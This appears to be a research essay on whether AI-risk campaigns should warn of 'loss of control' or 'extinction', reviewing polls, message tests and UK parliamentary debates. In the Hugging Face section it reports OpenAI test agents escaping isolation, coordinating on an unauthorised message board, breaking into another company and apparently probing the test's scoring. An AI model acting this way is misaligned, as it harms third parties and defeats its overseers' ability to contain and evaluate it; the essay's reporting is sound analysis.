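The third reason is close to the one that persuaded a PauseAI organiser to put extinction first. None of the four is really an argument against talking about control. Soares is criticising people who talk about job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use when they fear something else, and what he fears is losing control of a superintelligence. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI even asks governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch", a request that would suit ControlAI. MIRI explains in a footnote that it means international rules and procedures for halting AI development, so governments would be stopping the companies' work.

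### Does bluntness work?

Soares's evidence comes mostly from private conversations and from people who read his book before publication. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he reports that he and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. He also reports that most elected officials declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public.

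MIRI needs people in office to act, but most of the government figures whose praise Soares lists are described as former officials, and another is a retired general. People who no longer have to win elections or please a superior may find it easier to praise a book with this title. The general, Jack Shanahan, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction but wanted prudent steps against the worst case.

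Soares also describes an argument with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While the friend was helping to draft it, Soares advised making the threat of extinction much more explicit and giving the law strong enforcement powers. The drafters didn't do this, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He argued that politicians had discussed it as a burden on an ordinary industry because a bill requiring annual reports doesn't look like a response to the end of the world.

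He admits that the episode fits both theories and so doesn't favor either. The book's endorsements later made the friend slightly less confident, but the friend replied that even if courage worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023. This seems right, and it applies to every success attributed to wording in this period. AI was improving and the public was hearing more about it, so a message that politicians had rejected two years earlier might have done better with the same wording.

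*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that people who prefer a moderate message and people who prefer MIRI's both say what they honestly believe, and both think their own message is also better public relations. García Martínez could be added to the second group. When people's principles and tactics agree this neatly, their opinion of the tactics is weak evidence unless independent evidence supports it.

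Campaigns that lead with extinction also have to defend the claim. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that the book's central thesis "remains unproven" because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A commenter on MIRI's strategy document, who put the chance of extinction below 20%, complained that MIRI was far more confident than that and made no predictions that anyone could test beforehand. Another commenter drew a comparison with climate scientists, who can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing next month's weather. A third replied that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

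In *Would it have been better to use a title that fewer people*, a writer who thinks the book is basically right considered whether a milder title, perhaps ending in "everyone loses", could have won the support of more people worried about AI. The writer's answer was "maybe".

### Control by whom, and over what?

Unlike "extinction", "control" is easy to misunderstand, because its meaning depends on who is in control and what they control. A slogan usually leaves out one or the other.

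"Control" can mean people controlling machines or the public controlling companies. ControlAI means the first when it writes that we don't know how to control AI more powerful than us. The second appears in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, which quoted somebody on the urgent need to "rein in Big Tech's unchecked power" in the same issue that reported the signatures for the institute's superintelligence statement. That concern would make sense even if every AI system were perfectly obedient. Aguirre, the institute's executive director, has combined the two meanings in one question: "How can we trust any organization to control systems they can't predict or understand?" A reader could object to the organisation, the systems, or both.

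Control can also mean a few people ruling everyone else. An interviewer asked J. D. Vance, the US vice president, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His answer was mostly about China controlling AI rather than humans losing control of it. Soares, who tells the story, thought it was a good sign that Vance was engaging with the danger at all. Some of Soares's friends disagreed, because a politician who fears Chinese control of AI has a reason to race.

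Both sides of the argument over the proposed ban say they are trying to stop somebody from having too much control. Mowshowitz sums up Dean Ball and Sriram Krishnan's objection to a ban as the fear of a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". The phrase "unchecked power" also appears in the newsletter's complaint about Big Tech.

These meanings can conflict. Suppose engineers invent a shutdown command that works on any AI system, however intelligent, and one company owns it. People have gained control over machines, but the public has probably lost control to the company, which can now safely build something far more powerful than anything its rivals or regulators have. One researcher who thinks AI systems that accept correction are quite achievable has written that the prospect makes him uneasy for a similar reason. He expects people in power to choose systems that obey them,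 and his hopes depend partly on most people not being sociopaths.

### Is the breadth a fault?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's example, a farmer controls his fields and has a great harvest, but goes hungry because he can't cook. Control in this sense always depends on who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it.

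The paper finds that people often conflate losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to shape the world, implying that the first leads to the second without showing how. It also collects objections from philosophers and others. One is that humanity never had control and so can't lose it, a view that might well be shared by a cleaner whose employer introduces new software without asking her. Another is that control isn't always good, since self-control is usually a virtue but control over other people can amount to slavery.

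The definition is clear but wouldn't much help a campaign against superintelligence. By this standard, loss of control has long been possible, and AI far weaker than superintelligence can cause it. A campaigner who adopted the definition would have to explain why governments should ban only the most advanced systems.

An online discussion among people worried about AI illustrates this ambiguity. A canvasser for a political candidate was surprised that voters readily agreed when told that we could lose control of AI. A critic replied that the voters had agreed to something else. The critic argued that most hostility to AI is about its use by companies, employers and governments, which ordinary people can't control, so they take "loss of control" to mean their own lack of control over these institutions. The critic compared the canvasser to a UFO enthusiast who is delighted to hear that astronomers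 are worried about "the UFO problem", not realising that the astronomers mean people who believe in UFOs.

The critic may have underestimated the voters. Another participant found that the people he spoke to mostly asked whether AI would take their jobs or take over the world, though they took the first question more seriously. All of this is anecdotal, and canvassers elsewhere could easily hear different things.

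The canvasser defended the slogan's breadth. He argued that people lose heart when a conversation is about everyone dying soon, and that it's enough to establish that both sides are alarmed. Much of politics consists of people with different beliefs discovering that they want the same thing. Max Tegmark and Scott Alexander had similarly defended the superintelligence statement by arguing that people can agree on a demand before they agree on its details.

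The telescope argument works as long as both groups want the same thing. A voter who distrusts technology companies and one who fears extinction can both support audits, liability or a new regulator. The canvasser himself expected this agreement to end over a complete halt to AI development, which he thought would now cause a recession. He thought a serious movement for a halt would split the people worried about jobs from the people worried about extinction.

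## How has the public responded to the different wordings?

The canvasser and his critic both inferred what voters think from conversations and hunches. Pollsters have asked thousands of people about advanced AI since 2023, but no one seems to have published an experiment comparing how people react to randomly assigned warnings about control, extinction or alignment. Such an experiment would best settle the argument. Existing studies each answer part of the question, and campaign groups commissioned some of them.

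### A message test with no theme of control

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an online message test, in which researchers compare people's reactions to different wordings of a message. The test ran with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Future of Life Institute launched its superintelligence statement. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI and wants the public to press for regulation.

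The survey tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

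Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

This looks like a good reason for campaigners to stop talking about extinction, but it isn't evidence that they should talk about control instead. Loss of control wasn't one of the six themes, and Trippenbach and colleagues don't discuss a separate result for any message about it. If one of the three existential-risk messages mentioned control, its score was averaged with the other two.

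One message can also skew an average of only three. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better-written warning about extinction might also have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the style.

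The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message that persuades many people can still come last if the other 17 persuade more. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a senator. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of their own job as a political matter, and they often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk fared poorly. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond more to things that resemble their own lives. The first explanation would favour control wording, since a campaigner can warn about losing control without mentioning death. The third would count against both wordings, because few people have dealt with a machine they couldn't switch off. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they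 have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI, and they call for controlled studies of alternative framings.

The focus groups reported by Trippenbach and colleagues also give some support to the critic who thought voters hear "loss of control" as a complaint about companies. Well-educated city dwellers who worried about their jobs placed AI within what the researchers call "a wider narrative of loss of control". The two participants quoted on the subject talked about exploited labour and "tech bros" who see only dollar signs, and neither mentioned a machine that disobeys.

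An earlier survey suggests that people may find extinction wording implausible. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 possible harms. The Transformative Futures Institute funded the survey. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. Campaigners probably need to explain how extinction could happen rather than why it would be bad.

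### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to make that explanation more convincing. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to record their reaction to a message moment by moment. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. The summary does not identify a client or give group sizes or dial scores. Focus groups are small by design, so the results are better for suggesting ideas than measuring opinion.

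The script began with problems people already complain about, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposals for government action. In July, its case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found that case fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. ControlAI also begins its briefings for politicians with a list of eminent people, although its list includes many scientists and its audience is different.

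For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents could hack, and they broke in between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

The testing organisation METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to find the answers.

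Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Warnings that the July groups had regarded as conjecture now seemed real. The August groups met before METR published its findings, so they reacted to a less detailed story than the one available now.

It makes sense that the story would help. The break-in killed nobody, but it showed AI agents escaping the environment their developers had put them in. People who doubt that AI could ever threaten humanity usually doubt several steps in the argument, and escape is one of them. A real example of it could therefore make warnings about both extinction and control more believable.

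However, Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had rejected because they didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. The August participants could have been more worried because of any of these changes, because of other news, or because the groups happened to contain more anxious people. To isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story, Engagious would have had to test, in the same week, two scripts that differed only in that story.

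The August groups responded by naming films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thought the script's reference to science fiction gave people a familiar comparison for the risks. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that the same comparison can leave audiences thinking of an AI takeover as fiction.

One result from July matters more for what campaigners demand than for how they word it. Participants supported all six proposals whether or not they feared a catastrophe. One of these, a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis, is about as close to human control as a policy can get. The six proposals didn't include a ban on superintelligence, for which people might want a stronger reason.

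### What the 64% said

The Future of Life Institute's poll asked about a ban. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute promoted the results alongside its call for a prohibition.

Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which the poll defined much as the institute's statement defines superintelligence. The description included the claim that such AI might follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. It ended by explaining that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) sorts the answers as follows, with two figures worked out by subtraction:

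| How should superhuman AI be developed? | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Answers the pollster counts as "ambiguous" | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| No opinion recorded | About 4% |

The first two rows add up to 64%, the poll's most quoted figure. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported them separately and disclosed that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher. Fortune (2025) wrote that 64% agreed that superintelligence "shouldn't be developed until it's provably safe and controllable", and the institute's launch release described the figure in much the same way. That description fits 34% of respondents. The other 30% chose "never", so describing them as waiting for proof is misleading.

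The 5% are the people who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". In the launch release, Hardin described the figure as support for "the current status quo of unregulated development", but someone content with the status quo might well have chosen "normal business processes" instead. In the same release, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but his 95% includes the people who chose "normal business processes", along with everyone who gave an ambiguous answer or none. Even if both permissive answers count as support, opponents outnumber supporters by four to one.

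The same poll comes closest to a direct comparison of the wordings. Respondents rated six possible reasons for not developing superhuman AI. "AI systems becoming impossible to control" and "potential extinction of humanity" tied, with 66% calling each a good reason.

The two wordings remain roughly tied across different groups of people. Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what current AI can do. Among those who scored highest, 79% thought extinction was a good reason and 77% thought loss of control was. Among those who scored lowest, loss of control led extinction by 52% to 48%. The high-scoring group had only about 480 people and the low-scoring group about 300, so neither gap means much.

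A rough equivalent of alignment, "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways", came top of a separate list of reasons not to develop AI at the level of human experts, with 64%. Respondents were judging a less powerful technology, so this result isn't directly comparable with the other two, but the idea of misalignment evidently makes sense to people when a pollster puts it in ordinary words.

These ratings don't show how persuasive each wording is. The six reasons for not building superhuman AI all scored between 61% and 66%, which suggests that many people who disliked the technology approved of every reason. Respondents also saw all the reasons together, whereas a campaigner has to choose which one to give first to somebody who hasn't formed an opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) names "replacement"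 and "extinction" as the top reasons in the heading above these results, but leaves out control, which had tied for first place.

### Britain wants AI controlled, but by whom?

YouGov polled 2,344 adults in the United Kingdom for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. BGR noted that the poll was released with a statement by 16 British lawmakers. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73% wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence and 87% supported a safety regime for AI. ControlAI's summary gives the percentages without the full questions, so it is difficult to know what respondents had in mind.

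Among the prohibitions in ControlAI's policy plan, support was 75% for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, 63% for prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and 60% for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. The first describes a loss of control without using the phrase, and it was 15 points more popular than the prohibition based on intelligence.

ControlAI could reasonably take this as encouragement to talk about escape, although the three wordings describe different policies. A ban on AI that breaks out sounds as if the public would give up nothing, while a ban on AI smarter than humans might mean giving up a cure for cancer. People could prefer the first ban for that reason, whatever they think of the wording.

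"Control" can also bring to mind control by the government. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* reports a later YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults, conducted in December 2025 with the Minderoo Foundation as a partner. In it, 85% said the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. A slogan about keeping humans in control could therefore appeal to most people and still leave them wondering which humans would have that control.

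Diffusion also had respondents use dials to rate the persuasiveness of five policy messages from 0 to 100. The highest-rated messages named somebody responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages about protecting copyright, investing in infrastructure and safeguarding workers scored between 71 and 76. In a separate question, calling regulation a way to rein in billionaires' power over technology was the only framing that appealed to supporters of both the Greens and the right-wing party Reform UK. That framing concerns control over companies, and the survey doesn't show whether the same voters would respond to a warning about losing control of machines.

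### An hour about extinction at Harvard

The Harvard study concerns a very direct message about extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. After a 13-minute talk, he discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

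Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. The average probability they put on catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower probability and eight kept the same one.

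An extinction message didn't put this audience off. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of them gave a probability of roughly 50% or more before Soares spoke. They may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems.

The study's main question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone who expected AI to take power but leave everybody alive could give the same answer as someone who expected it to kill everybody. The study didn't include a second audience that heard a talk about control, so it can't show whether such a talk would have worked better.

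The difference in format may explain why this result differs from the message test. Respondents in that test judged existential risk from a short message, whereas the Harvard audience had an hour to hear the argument and raise objections. Extinction may work better as the subject of a lecture than as a slogan, so it might be useful to a campaigner who has a 45-minute meeting but not to one who has only a placard.

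### What objectors said in 2023

Some of the earliest evidence comes from an April 2023 survey of 2,444 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. It estimated that 4% of the population would choose AI from a list of dangers as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. In their daily lives, about 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all.

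After the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction that May, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count under more than one heading:

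- 36% said that other problems mattered more, often climate change.
- 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 21.6% thought that AI wasn't a threat yet.
- 8.8% thought that AI would stay under human control.

The last group is about 30 people. One wrote that "AI will always rely on humans", and another didn't see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". If the two samples are comparable, multiplying the 26% of the public who disagreed by the 8.8% of objectors who mentioned control gives about 2% of the public. Rethink Priorities warns against comparing them because it didn't weight the second sample to represent the population. The 30 people make up 2.7% of the second sample.

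Either way the figure is small, but it doesn't show that hardly anybody believes AI will stay under control. Respondents were explaining why they rejected a sentence about extinction that also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, so they naturally talked about extinction and other dangers. If the sentence had warned about losing control of AI, far more of them might have said that somebody could switch it off. Others who believe this may have agreed with the original statement, and Rethink Priorities didn't analyse the comments of people who agreed.

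Rethink Priorities suggested at the time that researchers test whether messages that mention extinction do better or worse than messages that don't.

### Why separate polls can't replace an experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared control, extinction and alignment wording while keeping everything else the same. Randomised studies of how people respond to information about AI have addressed other questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on AI's economic effects with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, varied the emotional tone of a warning about existential risk, but not its subject. A fearful version raised people's sense of danger most, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation most.

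Comparing results from different polls can be misleading. When Bryson Gillette asked the same 2,000 people about loss of control and extinction, the two tied. Separate polls show a gap of about 23 points. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about loss of control, while the Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race.

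Polls can get different results even when they use the same wording. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement with the extinction statement in 2023. That July, according to Kestin and Soares, 70% of US voters agreed with the same sentence in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The 11-point gap must come from something other than the wording, such as who took part, which answers they could choose or what they had read in the meantime. A similar gap between a poll about control and a poll about extinction therefore wouldn't show that the wording affected people's answers.

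Polls on stopping or slowing the most advanced AI illustrate the same difficulty:

| Poll | Sample | What people could support | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | US, April 2023 | A pause on some AI research | 51% |
| AI Policy Institute | US, before 2025 | Rules to prevent superintelligence altogether | 63% |
| ControlAI | Britain, January 2025 | Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% |
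| Verasight | US, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute | US, September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI, either ever or until it can be controlled and made safe | 64% |

The AI Policy Institute's figure comes from PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, which reported on a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives the result from 1,509 adults. The Verasight question, which didn't mention control or extinction, got the highest support in the table. This might mean that the public would back a pause however campaigners described the danger, but it might equally mean that the word "temporary" reassured respondents.

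Rethink Priorities suspected that its wording explained why it found less support for a pause than YouGov, which had recently found between 58% and 61% in favour. One version of YouGov's question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter. Rethink Priorities said that "some" had, and added that others disagreed.

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. All participants would read the same paragraph about superintelligence and the same demand, such as a prohibition, with only the sentence about the danger changed. A third would read that people could lose control of the system, a third that it could kill everyone, and a third that it could pursue goals its developers never intended. If support were around 60%, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The total of 4,500 is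 well under half the number who took part in the experiment on AI's economic effects.

The researchers should also ask people again a week later. In Diffusion's dial tests, messages that offered hope without naming anyone responsible did well while people were listening but "collapsed on reflection".

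## How have lawmakers in Britain, Canada and Germany responded?

In Britain, lawmakers who support ControlAI have signed its statement, spoken for the campaign in debates, and formally proposed amendments or bills. Some Canadian lawmakers have signed the statement, and the campaign in Germany is at an earlier stage. None of the three countries seems to have enacted anything that ControlAI proposed.

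### What 125 signatures amount to

By 5 May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement. Of these, 93 were in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 were in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

These figures come from an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the group and belong to it, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. The two authors disclose all of this. They conclude that ControlAI, which supplied some of their data, deserves more funding.

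They put the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians but don't say how many parliamentarians they counted. The sizes of the legislatures at the time give a lower share:

| Legislature | Seats | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 650 | About 46 | 7% |
| House of Lords | About 800 | About 46 | 6% |
| Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | 279 | 32 | 11% |
| Total | About 1,730 | 125 | 7% |

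The House of Lords has no fixed size, but the total share is about 7% for any membership between 750 and 850. A share of 8.9% implies roughly 1,400 seats, close to the number in the two Westminster houses alone. The calculation may have included the devolved signatories but not the devolved seats.

ControlAI's signing rate seems to have risen. In May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers it had briefed had signed. A year later, lgonza and the co-author reported 48.5%. The later figure covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, and it excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began, so the two rates may not have been calculated the same way.

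The later rate of 48.5% also does not account for many of the signatures. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different undecided politician, that rate would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 people must have signed in some other way. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Others may have come through colleagues, since García Martínez says support eventually spread from one parliamentarian to another.

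### Was ControlAI unusually fast?

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which were chosen for variety and which it describes as relatively successful. They range from a Greenpeace campaign that collected pledges from voters to a group of Conservative MPs who opposed climate policies. The assessment concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of the nine campaigns.

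How quickly ControlAI has won support compared with other campaigns depends on which supporters are counted. It gathered 125 signatures in 16 months, or about 94 a year, twice the rate of Zero Hour, a small group that wants a new law on climate and nature. But Zero Hour's supporters are mostly MPs, while ControlAI's include many peers and members of devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs, both campaigns average about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in its first year. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law averaged nearly 120 MPs a year, although they only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion.

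The assessment measures ControlAI's rate from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from then would cut the rate by about a fifth.

ControlAI's speed was therefore good but not exceptional, though its circumstances were more unusual. About three people did the work, they had no contacts in Parliament, and the subject was unfamiliar to most politicians. When they started, the US representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement about extinction from AI. The People's Pledge, by contrast, could rely on sympathetic newspapers and a public that already wanted a referendum.

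The total has hardly changed since. Ahmed (2026) still gave it as "more than 125" on 30 July in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* By then, ControlAI was asking its supporters to do something harder than sign its original statement.

### Two debates in the Lords

In January 2026, the House of Lords held two short debates on superintelligence. Each began with a question to the government and ended with a minister's reply, without a vote.

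Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January. According to the official record, Hansard (2026), he asked what the government was doing to ensure that advanced AI "remains safe and controllable". He quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned of AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech and made three requests similar to the group's own. He wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, prevent anyone from building it in Britain, and champion an international ban.

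He also told the committee that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. This overstates Amodei's estimate, much as ControlAI's 2023 campaign page did.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January and also thanked ControlAI. He asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). He pointed out that countries had agreed on nuclear arms control during the Cold War and later banned chemical weapons. He also cited Mary Warnock's committee on human fertilisation, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, although scientists could then keep them alive for only two days. He wanted Britain to think about superintelligence equally early.

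In both debates, far more people talked about control than about extinction:

| | 8 January | 29 January |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers, including the minister | 13 | 11 |
| Said "control" or a related word | 9 | 6 |
| Said "extinction" | 3 | 2 |

The count leaves out a whip who only reminded everyone of the time limit, and mentions of ControlAI's name. Fairfax's question contained the word "controllable", which may have prompted others to use it. But Hunt mentioned neither control nor extinction in his question, and control still came up more often. Some peers also described extinction without using the word. Hunt, for example, mentioned biological weapons that could destroy all life on earth.

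The speakers meant different things by control. Baroness Kidron, who belongs to no party, said AI would evade control "because we have designed systems in which no one is responsible". She cited a £240 million defence contract with the American company Palantir, and wanted Britain to be able to inspect such systems and stop using them. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, feared that a small group might control a superintelligence and leave everyone else powerless, and also that the superintelligence itself might control everyone.

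### Agreeing about control, disagreeing about a ban

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, used the language of control most clearly in either debate. "Control is the key issue," she said, and policies that failed to keep it could end in disaster. But she thought a moratorium was impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. She preferred requiring companies to report what they were building and submit to audits.

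Of the ten speakers other than the minister, five favoured a moratorium or prohibition and five doubted or opposed it. After talking to colleagues at two British AI institutes, Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He instead asked the government to consult on regulating general AI and to weigh the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to allow safety tests of their models, as they were already doing voluntarily. Lord Patel feared weapons that "we cannot control" but said moratoriums don't work and might delay medical research.

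Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first. He argued that such a project would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, which needs huge facilities. Supporters of chip tracking disagree, because they expect large clusters of processors to be hard to hide. Markham also spent much of his speech attacking a "one-sided moratorium". Hunt had asked for an international one, though Markham's objection would still matter if an international agreement left anyone out.

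Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, replied to such doubts by citing the treaty that protects the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years, but the last countries did not join until 2009. The treaty is still a good example of international cooperation.

### Why ministers say existing regulators can cope

Both ministers agreed that humans should stay in control. Lord Leong, replying to Fairfax, said, "Safety is not about stopping progress. It is about maintaining human control over advances." Baroness Lloyd, replying to Hunt, said AI had to remain "secure and controllable". Neither minister promised a ban or used the word "extinction", although peers in both debates had asked the government to acknowledge that risk.

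The word "control" made it easy for ministers to agree with the campaigners' goal while rejecting their policy. It would be unfair to blame the word alone, because ministers did not address the requests about extinction either.

The British government argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so officials should mostly regulate it where people use it, and that existing regulators know the risks in their own fields. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, data protection and equality law already apply, and the financial regulator understands banking better than a new AI regulator would. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies that break online safety law up to £18 million or 10% of their revenue, whichever is greater.

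Leong doubted that one bill could cover all of AI, which involves data centres, data, models and products. He said the government was still working out which of these to regulate. He argued that without a shared scientific understanding, ministers might underreact to real threats or hold back innovation needlessly.

Both ministers relied on the AI Security Institute for the most advanced models. This government body had tested more than 30 of them, and the ministers said companies had used its findings to improve safeguards. The institute was also distributing up to £15 million for research into keeping AI controllable. Lloyd added that Britain would be safest if it could compete in AI, because it matters who builds and influences the models.

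Regulating the use of AI sector by sector is reasonable for a bank's loan software, but it doesn't obviously help with a system that becomes dangerous before anyone uses it. Clement-Jones interrupted Leong to ask whether the policy let developers of general AI escape regulation. In the second debate, he argued that regulating use by sector could not work for something more intelligent than the regulator. The attack on Hugging Face six months later strengthened his case. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, when there was no bank, hospital or other customer whose regulator could have stepped in.

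City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that the technology department answered the campaign's first 100 signatories by insisting that AI was already regulated. That position was hard to reconcile with Labour's election manifesto, which had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) noted. The promise suggests that Labour did not think existing regulators were enough. The LabourList article blamed the delay on competing priorities.

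Ministers heard from companies much more often than from campaigners. Using official disclosures, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament. That focus may explain why ControlAI has little influence over policy despite its many signatures.

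### An emergency off-switch

On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment known as NC12 to a government cyber security bill already before Parliament. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru backed it.

The amendment would let a senior minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes how it would work:

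1. Data centres install equipment that can carry out a shutdown order, and they practise using it.
2. In an emergency, the minister gives the operator as much notice as possible.
3. The operator can challenge the decision in the High Court.
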